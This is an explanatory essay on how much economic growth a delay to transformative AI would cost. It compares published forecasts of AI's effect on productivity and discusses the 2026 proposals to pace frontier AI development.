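# How much economic growth would be lost by delaying transformative AI

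## What is measured when growth is delayed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. During 2026, researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies proposed slowing or limiting the development of the most capable systems, usually called frontier AI, mostly to give safety work time to keep up. Such a limit has an economic cost because any extra output from more capable systems would arrive later. The cost depends on how much extra output one expects, and published forecasts of that output differ by a factor of several hundred.

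*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of how AI will affect growth. The lowest is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years. The highest comes from GATE, a model built at the research group Epoch AI, in which the world economy is growing 30 percent a year by 2035.

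If the gains arrived one year late, the American economy would, on Acemoglu's estimate, be about 0.07 percent smaller than otherwise in each of the ten years, assuming output rises in step with productivity. The total loss would be less than 1 percent of a single year's output. The loss is much larger on GATE's numbers, with the economy about to grow by 30 percent a year. One more year of growth at 3 percent, roughly today's world rate, would raise output from 100 units to 103 instead of 130. Output would then stay about a fifth lower than it would have been for as long as the fast growth lasts.

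### Output and productivity

Output is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is measured as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next. A rise in the growth rate from 2 percent to 3 percent is an increase of one percentage point, or 50 percent.

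Output can grow because people work more hours or because they have more capital to work with, meaning machines, buildings and software. It can also grow because the same labour and capital yield more than before. Economists track this last source as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They usually find it by subtraction, using the identity

growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked

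where α is capital's share of national income, very roughly a third in rich countries. Suppose output grows by 2.5 percent in a year in which capital grows by 3 percent and hours by 0.75 percent. Capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for half a point, so TFP has grown by 1 percent.

Labour productivity, a simpler measure, is output per hour worked. In the same example, it grows by 1.75 percent because workers have more equipment per hour worked as well as better methods.

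A gain in TFP normally leads to a larger gain in labour productivity, because better technology makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it and capital per worker rises. Once capital has caught up with output, the gain in labour productivity is the TFP gain divided by (1 − α), or about one and a half times as large. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a multiplier of about that size. The ratio is similar in a 2024 OECD estimate, recorded by Cunningham, that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth in the United States, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

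None of these measures captures everything people gain from a technology. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, note that GDP may miss part of AI's benefit to welfare. A cheap cure for a disease may add years to many lives but very little to GDP. An estimate of the output lost to delay would not count those years of life.

### Why the published forecasts do not line up

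Cunningham's table lists every forecast in one column, headed "annual excess growth". This helps show the spread, but the column contains several kinds of numbers.

The table mixes productivity figures with output figures. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. In their model, GDP ends the decade almost 30 percent higher than it otherwise would, and the table lists this as around 2.5 points of extra growth a year. They took the productivity assumption from earlier work, including a Goldman Sachs report that has its own row in the table, so the two rows are not independent evidence.

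The largest entries, GATE's 30 percent and the 18 percent from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, are total growth rates for the world economy, not the growth that AI would add. Subtracting today's growth would make little difference to figures this large, but it would greatly change a forecast of 3 or 4 percent.

The estimated loss also depends on which economies are measured. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, but to raise global GDP by only 7 percent over a decade, or about 0.7 points a year. A 2025 OECD study of the G7 countries found that gains in several of them would be up to 50 percent smaller than in the United States and Britain, partly because finance and information technology make up less of their economies.

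The estimates also cover different periods. Goldman's ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted the technology, so they have no fixed start date. An International Monetary Fund estimate for Europe covers five years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. That averages 0.15 points a year over the first decade and about 0.07 over the half-century. The half-century average matches Acemoglu's figure, but over the ten years both projections cover, Penn Wharton's is about twice Acemoglu's.

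### Compounding

One way around some of these difficulties is to ask how large the economy will be at a given date and work back to the growth rate. Moll and Imas recommend this because people judge levels better than rates. An economy that grows at a rate g for n years becomes (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size, since each year's growth also applies to what earlier years added.

Small differences in g therefore produce very large differences in output. After 15 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year is about 1.35 times its original size. At 4.7 percent it has doubled, and at 16.6 percent it is ten times as large, reaching a hundred times after another 15 years. At 30 percent it doubles roughly every two years and eight months and is about fifty times as large after 15 years.

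The later growth speeds up, the faster it must be to reach a given level of output by the same date. If output is to double in 15 years but grows at only 2 percent a year for the first five, it must grow at about 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten. Moll and Imas conclude that growth of 4 to 5 percent would already be massive, though it sounds modest beside the forecasts of AI company leaders.

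### Level effects and growth effects

A technology has what economists call a level effect when it permanently raises output by some percentage but growth then returns to its old rate. If the growth rate stays higher, they call it a growth effect. The two can look identical for the first few years.

Take an economy that produces 100 units and would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. In one version, AI adds a percentage point to growth for five years and then adds nothing. In the other, it adds a percentage point to growth every year.

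| Year | Without AI's gain | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 103.0 |
| 5 | 110.4 | 115.9 | 115.9 |
| 6 | 112.6 | 118.2 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 128.0 | 134.4 |

An economy with a level effect and one with a growth effect can't be told apart in the first five years. By year ten, the level effect still raises output by 5 percent, while the growth effect raises it by about 10 percent. By year twenty, the figures are 5 and 22 percent.

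A delay also affects the two economies differently. If AI's gain arrives a year late, the economy with the level effect loses about one unit of output in each of the first five years and nothing from year six on. As long as the extra growth continues, the economy with the growth effect stays about 1 percent below where it would have been without the delay. In year ten, for example, it produces 133.1 units instead of 134.4.

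Published forecasts include both level and growth effects, sometimes in a single scenario. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2023, reasoned that if AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and such work is about 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. They spread this level effect over ten years. They then added one percentage point to annual growth, arguing that more productive researchers would also speed up innovation. With both effects, output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a 33 percent rise in their baseline. Much of the difference comes from the extra point of annual growth, for which the 18 percent calculation provides no evidence.

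### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Some authors define transformative AI by its effect on growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a definition from Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as AI that drives gross world product to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate of about 3 percent. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown more slowly, by about 2 percent a year since 1900, because world output also reflects rising population and poorer countries catching up. Davidson calls growth explosive only when world output grows by more than 30 percent a year.

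Cotra's definition suits the question of when transformative AI might arrive, but it assumes part of the answer to how much growth a delay would lose. If AI counts as transformative only once the world economy grows by 20 percent a year, then delaying it loses a lot of growth by definition, and the AI in Acemoglu's estimate does not qualify. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution does not specify a growth rate. In any case, a pause would apply to the next generation of models regardless of their effect on output.

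The dates a forecast covers matter as much as its definitions. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so both positions could be right.

### The proposals of 2026, and the delay they would cause

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was among the signatories. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then an agreement among democracies to limit the rate of progress, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain "an extra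 year or two" and ruled out a halt to training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing speed limits into law, but still called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei is also among those who expect the most from AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth", and Moll and Imas cite him for a figure of 10 to 15 percent a year. By his own forecast, the delay he is asking for would therefore sacrifice a lot of growth.

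The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a longer delay. In July it published a plan to postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A month later it published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives American regulators four options: a temporary pause on improving models, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, a rule that only older models may assist AI research, and a limit on the risk each company may take.

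At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, read this as a way of setting no limits. Earlier that November, nonprofits including Public Citizen had gone to court in San Francisco to block further frontier development by five companies (Claims Journal, November 2026).

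A pause is a policy that halts or slows frontier AI development. The delay is how many years later AI's output gains arrive as a result. The length of a pause is a poor guide to the length of the delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes the two by measuring how many months later each level of capability arrives than it would have with development at full speed.

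Gan's model shows how far they can diverge. In it, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Computing power doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. The total research needed is therefore proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83.

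Suppose a regulator stops capability research for the first 12 months while the laboratory keeps installing chips. The laboratory reaches the endpoint at the month T for which 2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, a little after month 23, so the pause delays the endpoint by about five months. The first new capabilities still come a full year late, but the laboratory restarts with four times the computing power and recovers some of the lost time. Halving research's share of computing power throughout, with no pause, would delay the endpoint by about four months.

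The result depends heavily on how fast computing power grows, and Gan describes the assumed rate as a fast case. If computing power grew more slowly, the pause would cause a longer delay, and if the stock of chips stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months.

Delaying new capabilities also need not delay all of AI's economic output. Under the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, companies could use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. Businesses could keep adopting those models, and only the gains that depend on better models would be delayed.

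## The forecasts of less than one percentage point a year

Most of the small forecasts come from the same formula. Economists estimate how much of the economy's work AI will affect and how much cheaper AI will make that work, then multiply the two. Their results differ about tenfold because their estimates differ. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, arrives at a similar figure without the formula. He argues that people and institutions will be slow to use AI, however capable it becomes.

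### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a small improvement in one part of an economy raises productivity in the whole economy in proportion to the size of that part:

gain in TFP = share of GDP affected × average cost saving there

Suppose that work worth 5 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent cheaper to do. The economy can then produce what it did before with 0.5 percent fewer resources, or about 0.5 percent more with the same resources. The gain depends only on the work's share of GDP and the percentage reduction in its cost. Even a machine that halves the cost of an activity worth 1 percent of GDP raises TFP by only half a percent.

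The theorem assumes that markets already put labour and capital to their best use, and it is exact only for small changes. When the cost of something falls a lot, people change how much of it they buy, so its share of the economy changes. The formula also estimates a rise in the level of output, which grows only if AI spreads to more work or cuts costs further.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) applies the theorem to the United States over ten years. Its task-based model treats the economy as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. In this model, AI can take over a task or make the person doing it more productive.

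To estimate the share of the economy affected, Acemoglu started from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had estimated with GPT-4's help how much of each work task AI could do. By these ratings, about 20 percent of American work, weighted by wages, was exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do a large part of it. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that for tasks involving computer vision, using AI would be worth the cost in only 23 percent of the exposed cases. He applied their figure to all exposed work, which left 4.6 percent of the economy.

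The cost saving came from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer service staff by 14 percent. The average is 27 percent. Labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the affected work, so total costs fall by 14.4 percent. The gain in TFP is then

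0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over the whole decade. When Acemoglu allowed for cheaper chips, or for the larger time savings that another experiment found among programmers, the total was still only around 0.9 percent. The figure of 0.71 percent that many writers quote comes from a draft of April 2024, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

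Acemoglu considers even 0.66 percent too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task it is clear what a good result looks like. In a hard one, success depends on context, and a system can learn mainly by copying what people do. His research assistant sorted a sample of 500 exposed tasks by hand, and an algorithm trained on the sample then classified all 4,089. It rated keeping equipment service records as almost certainly easy and interviewing credit card applicants as probably hard. About 73 percent of the exposed work turned out to be easy. Acemoglu then assumed that AI saves about a quarter as much on hard tasks as on easy ones:

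0.0334 × 0.144 + 0.0126 × 0.037 = 0.0053

This lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent. Acemoglu calls the assumptions behind the split speculative, but they make little difference to the result. Even if every exposed task were easy, the gain would only return to 0.66 percent.

To account for the investment that follows a gain in TFP, Acemoglu multiplies the gain by 1.75, which is 1/(1 − 0.43), where 0.43 is his figure for capital's share of income in private business. The resulting estimate is that GDP will be 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher after ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, and finish within ten years, GDP will be 1.4 to 1.56 percent higher, which is still only about 0.15 percentage points a year.

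The low result depends much more on the 4.6 percent than on the time savings. Even if AI did all the affected tasks with no human labour, TFP would rise by roughly 0.046 × 0.53, or 2.5 percent over the decade, because labour is about 53 percent of those tasks' cost. Better AI would add little to growth if it only did the same tasks better.

In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu explained why he expected so small a share. He ruled out occupations that deal heavily with the physical world, such as construction and cleaning, and those in which social interaction is central, such as psychiatry. He expected gains to come slowly even in the remaining occupations. Doctors, for example, could use AI in diagnosis only once the models became much more reliable.

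### Other numbers in the same formula

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula two months after Acemoglu's draft and estimated a gain about ten times as large. Multiplying the ratios in the last column together gives this factor of about ten.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed work where AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
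| Saving in labour cost | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Spread over ten years, 6.8 percent is 0.68 percentage points a year. The labour share of 0.57 comes from Acemoglu's draft. He later changed it to about 0.53, which is enough to explain why his own total fell from 0.71 to 0.66 percent.

Aghion and Bunel's strongest argument concerns the share of exposed tasks in which AI is profitable. Acemoglu's main estimate keeps that share at 23 percent for a decade, although the figure reflects computing costs at the time of Svanberg's study. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, in line with recent experience. In Svanberg's projections, AI would then be profitable in about half of exposed tasks after ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about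 80 percent.

Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent figure for exposure is harder to defend. It comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires rather than its separate tasks. A job can count as exposed on this measure even if AI helps with only part of it, so applying a 40 percent saving to the whole job may overstate the gain. They acknowledge that the study does not measure a share of GDP, but assume the GDP share would be similar.

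Their labour saving is higher partly because they include the programmers, who worked 56 percent faster with an AI assistant. They also appear to use the 25 percent gain that customer service staff reached after some months, whereas Acemoglu used the average of 14 percent.

Aghion and Bunel get a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year when they use the lowest value they found for every input, and 1.24 when they use the highest. Their preferred set of inputs gives 0.68, which they call their median estimate, although it isn't the median of a statistical distribution.

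They also tried a simpler method that doesn't involve counting tasks. European productivity grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster when factories electrified in the 1920s, and American productivity grew 0.8 points a year faster during the computer and internet boom around 2000. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to growth for a decade. The comparison can't show whether AI will match those earlier technologies. In both methods, the extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI.

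Estimates of exposure also depend on how the task ratings are interpreted. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast, used the same ratings as Acemoglu but found 40 percent of the American economy exposed instead of 20. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do: none, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For convenience, they also gave the groups evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half the task, and so left out the entire 50 to 90 percent group. Arnon counted those tasks at 70 percent.

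Arnon's reading follows the groups' original definitions, so it is probably the better one. Replacing 20 percent with 40 in Acemoglu's calculation doubles the ten-year gain to about 1.3 percent. If AI also pays in half of exposed tasks rather than 23 percent, the gain is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.144 = 0.029

or about 0.3 points a year. This still uses Acemoglu's own cost savings and assumes no improvement in what AI can do, so his evidence supports a figure several times larger than his headline result.

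Arnon's own forecast is lower than that because he keeps the 23 percent as a starting point and allows time for adoption. In his forecast, AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP at first, rising to about 15 percent over two decades, while the saving in labour costs grows from 25 to 40 percent. Businesses adopt AI at roughly the pace of earlier technologies such as the personal computer, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using by the end of the first decade. The boost to American TFP growth is 0.01 points in 2025 and peaks at about 0.2 in 2032. It then fades to a little under 0.04 points and stays there because the industries that gain most from AI also grow faster and become a larger share of the economy. These yearly gains add up to the 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075 mentioned earlier.

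### The OECD and European estimates

In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) added links between industries. Their model, built at the OECD, combines measured savings on individual tasks with exposure to AI and likely adoption to estimate the effects across the economy. For example, when AI makes legal work cheaper, costs also fall for every firm that buys legal services. As noted earlier, they estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years.

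They have since raised the range to 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth, according to a revised abstract that the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か*, copied from an American Economic Association conference listing. Another OECD study from 2025 gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for countries with high exposure and wide adoption, such as the United States and Britain, so the top of its range is above one point. The two ranges agree well, allowing for the difference between TFP and labour productivity.

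Estimates for Europe are lower. For a 2024 conference of the European Central Bank (ECB), Antonin Bergeaud used the task-based approach to estimate a gain of 0.29 points a year for the euro area. An ECB blog post of March 2025 gave about 0.35 points a year, or 3.5 percent over ten years. A year later, the ECB board member Philip Lane presented newer scenarios by the bank's staff in a speech, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane 2026). In these scenarios, AI adds about 0.2 points a year to euro area TFP growth over a decade if it spreads like earlier technologies, and 0.3 to 0.4 points if adoption continues from its fast start.

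The slow scenario already looks out of date in one respect. It assumes that 40 percent of employees will use AI after ten years, but the ECB's own survey found that 40 percent were using it in 2025. Many of them use it lightly, however, and only 7 percent of euro area firms reported significant use.

Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors reached similar figures without counting tasks. They projected AI's contribution from past investment in software, data and research, and from what that investment had added to growth. According to the talk summary in MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, their central long-run estimate is that AI adds as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Because they base this estimate on earlier digital technology, they too assume that AI's effects will be similar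 in size to those of past technologies.

### What these studies leave out

The time savings in these calculations mostly come from tools released in 2022 and 2023. Noy and Zhang's writers used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, and the programmers used an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code. In each case a person did the task with some help from AI. AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks by themselves, came later.

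The studies allow for some progress. Acemoglu notes that the exposure ratings account for software that developers were expected to build on top of language models. Arnon lets the savings grow over time, but they reach 40 percent only after decades, which is no more than ChatGPT had already achieved in the writing experiment. None of the studies models a system that can do most office work unaided.

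These forecasts also count only some of the ways AI could raise output. Acemoglu lists four: automating tasks, helping workers with tasks they still do, improving machines in work that is already automated, and creating new tasks. He quantifies only the first two. He also leaves out faster scientific progress because he considers large advances of this kind unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online critique, goes through the four channels and examines why his estimate is so much smaller than those of many other academic economists. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call their own estimate of 0.68 points a lower bound because it does not include AI's help in producing new ideas.

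Acemoglu answers that some new tasks would do harm, such as those involving deepfakes, addictive social media and cyberattacks. He suggests that these could raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off. This is a reason to doubt that GDP measures welfare, but it doesn't lower the GDP forecast. If harmful services raise output, delaying AI loses more output, even though people may be better off without that output.

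Acemoglu's reply about future AI is that widespread automation will not arrive in the next few years, contrary to the predictions of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Hemmadi (2026) reported this in April 2026 in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*. In May, MIT Technology Review asked him whether agents and other advances had changed his mind. They had not, according to the headline of a reprint, CuencaHighLife's *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*. In June, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gave Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, almost the same as his estimate for hard tasks two years earlier.

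By October, Acemoglu granted that current models have impressive capabilities. But in an exchange with the economist Joshua Gans (*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans 2026), he suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He described real intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings. If he is right, AI systems could excel at some tasks and still be unable to take over most jobs, and the affected share of the economy would stay small. That possibility does not justify keeping the share at 4.6 percent, because the 23 percent figure used to calculate it reflects what AI cost to use several years ago. Better or cheaper models would raise the 23 percent figure even if they never became generally intelligent.

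Because of this narrow scope, the studies roughly measure the gains from existing AI, many of which businesses might still collect during a pause.

### Cowen's half a point

Cowen accepts that AI models will become very capable but still expects modest growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he put the boost at half a percentage point a year, a figure he called "very much a guess" and did not derive from a model. In 2023 he had guessed a quarter to half a point for the United States, according to Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023).

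One of Cowen's reasons is that slow-moving industries tend to take up a growing share of the economy. When software becomes cheaper to make, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on services such as health care and education. Government, nonprofits, universities and much of health care together account for about half of American GDP, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly, according to TBPN Digest's summary of a January 2026 interview, *Tyler Cowen AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped* (2026). If AI adds nothing to growth in that half, it must add a full percentage point in the other half to raise total growth by half a point.

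Cowen also expects human bottlenecks to limit what AI can achieve. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but regulators approve drugs at the same pace, patients get few extra treatments. When people and AI work together, the weakest member of the team can set the pace. Cowen thinks the weakest member will soon usually be a human, and that making the AI smarter will then help very little.

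He also points out that American growth has rarely stayed far from 2 percent for long, despite great changes in technology. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) opens with a graph of the same pattern, showing American income per person since 1870 against a steady 2 percent line. It then summarises an article's forecast that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

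Newer AI models weaken this argument less than Acemoglu's, because Cowen never assumed that AI would stay weak. But none of his reasons supports half a point over, say, one and a half. Steady growth in the past is also limited evidence about AI, since earlier machines still needed people to do most of the thinking. Cowen allowed in the January interview that a full point is possible. In the lowest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, AI adds slightly less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030.

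Over one decade, Cowen's guess comes to less than Aghion and Bunel's estimate, but he describes a growth effect rather than a level effect like theirs. In his 2023 example, American income per person starts at almost $80,000 and after fifty years reaches almost $215,000 at 2 percent annual growth, or almost $275,000 at 2.5 percent, which is about 28 percent more. Arnon expects AI to raise output by 3.7 percent over the same length of time, to 2075.

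## The forecasts of one to five percentage points a year

Some forecasters expect AI to raise growth about as much as electric motors and computers did, or somewhat more. In their highest forecasts, the American economy grows by 4 or 5 percent a year. Several of the best-known figures are total growth rates like this one, which include about 2 points of growth that would happen without AI.

### The estimates of 2023

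Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs published their estimate of just under 1.5 points a year in March 2023. They examined the work activities in more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 types of activity, provided the task was no more than moderately difficult. They left out outdoor and physical work because they did not consider robots. They assumed that AI would probably replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job's tasks, and would help the worker if it could do between 10 and 49 percent. On these assumptions, AI would replace about 7 percent of American workers, help 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. Productivity would be about 15 percent higher after roughly ten years, according to Cunningham's summary.

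Briggs and Kodnani noted that the electric motor and the personal computer had each brought a boost of about this size. Each boost began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. If AI took as long after the release of ChatGPT, its boost would begin in the 2040s.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek published their Brookings estimate two months later. They started from the official projection of 1.5 percent annual productivity growth. Their estimate that AI would raise the level of productivity by 18 percent over ten years adds about 1.7 points a year, close to Goldman's figure. They added another point for faster innovation, so productivity would grow by about 4.2 percent a year in the first decade and 2.5 percent after that.

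### Anthropic's estimate and Jack Clark's

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied 100,000 conversations with the company's model Claude and estimated that the AI models of the time could raise annual American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, TIME reported. That would double the average rate since 2019.

The researchers identified the task in each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. They valued the saved time at the wages of the relevant occupation, weighted each task by its importance in the economy, and added up the savings. They assumed that AI would take ten years to spread fully. With labour's share at 60 percent, the equivalent gain in TFP is 0.6 × 1.8, or about 1.1 points a year.

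This is about sixteen times Acemoglu's estimate. Much of the difference comes from Acemoglu's assumption that AI would be worth using in only 4.6 percent of the economy.

Some of the researchers' other assumptions probably make their figure too high. They left out the time people spend checking Claude's answers or working on the task outside the conversation, and they assumed that workers use all the time they save to do more work. Claude's time estimates could be wrong in either direction, though the researchers compared them with real data and found them acceptable. On the other hand, they assumed that AI would not improve for ten years, so the 1.8 points are an estimate of what existing models could add.

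Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a forecast that does allow for better models. In March 2025, Tyler Cowen asked him for his best estimate of American growth ten years ahead, and Clark said 3 to 5 percent (Marginal Revolution, *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark*, 2025). Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025) contrasts this with the 20 to 30 percent that more optimistic technologists predict. Cowen put current growth at 2.2 percent, so even Clark's 5 percent means that AI adds a little under 3 points.

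Clark's reasons resemble Cowen's. He said he asks Claude for reassurance when his baby bumps its head, but that his health provider will act only on what a human nurse tells it. He expected customers to keep preferring human salespeople, and large established companies to resist change more than governments do. He also saw a high chance of a political movement to protect existing jobs by law.

In June 2026 Clark said he was surprised that AI had already "functionally automated all of coding", according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. Clark doubted that the wider world could stay normal for long, but still thought the change would take time to spread. His 5 percent forecast rested mostly on institutions being slow, so AI improving faster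 than he expected is only a weak reason to raise it.

### The 2026 survey of economists

One company's view may be unusual. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much wider group: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

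*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the results, describes the participants as leading economists, which somewhat overstates their standing. Nearly all of them specialised in AI or in growth and technology, but only two came from the researchers' list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. About 63 percent had never published in one of the top five economics journals. They were also younger and more often European than the economists the researchers had invited. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, which changed the results very little.

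Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The descriptions did not specify how widely businesses would use AI. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The table gives the economists' answers.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of US growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
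| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14% | 3.3% |

The economists also forecast growth without assuming any scenario. Their median forecast was 2.5 percent a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, close to the 2.4 percent of the previous five years. Most official and private forecasts are lower and show growth slowing, from about 2 percent in the late 2020s to between 1.3 and 1.6 percent in the late 2040s.

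The difference between scenarios is a better guide to what AI adds. By 2029, forecast growth is 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. For the late 2040s, the median growth forecast under rapid progress was 3.5 percent among economists, 4.0 percent among superforecasters and 5.3 percent among the AI experts from companies and policy institutes. Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' view as about 4 percent. On the economists' figures, the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under rapid progress than in their overall forecast.

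Even 4 percent has a precedent, since American growth averaged 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, but the workforce was growing faster then. Under rapid progress, the economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. This helps explain why they expect output per hour to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s but total output to grow by only 3.5 percent.

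The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. Some doubted that a developed economy could keep up double-digit growth, because none ever has. They were far from certain, though. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist saw a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent.

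The 3.3 percent forecast provides little evidence about an economy with very advanced AI, because the period it covers ends before AI has to reach the abilities described. The 3.5 percent forecast provides more. By the late 2040s, businesses would have had about fifteen years to adopt machines that outperform people at most tasks, yet the economists still expect AI to add only one or two percentage points to growth. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

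Another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, already thought rapid progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Many economists would probably now give the rapid scenario more than a 14 percent chance.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that the forecasts differ mainly because forecasters expect AI to progress at different rates. Karger and colleagues could test this because the survey had separate questions about AI's progress and its effect on growth.

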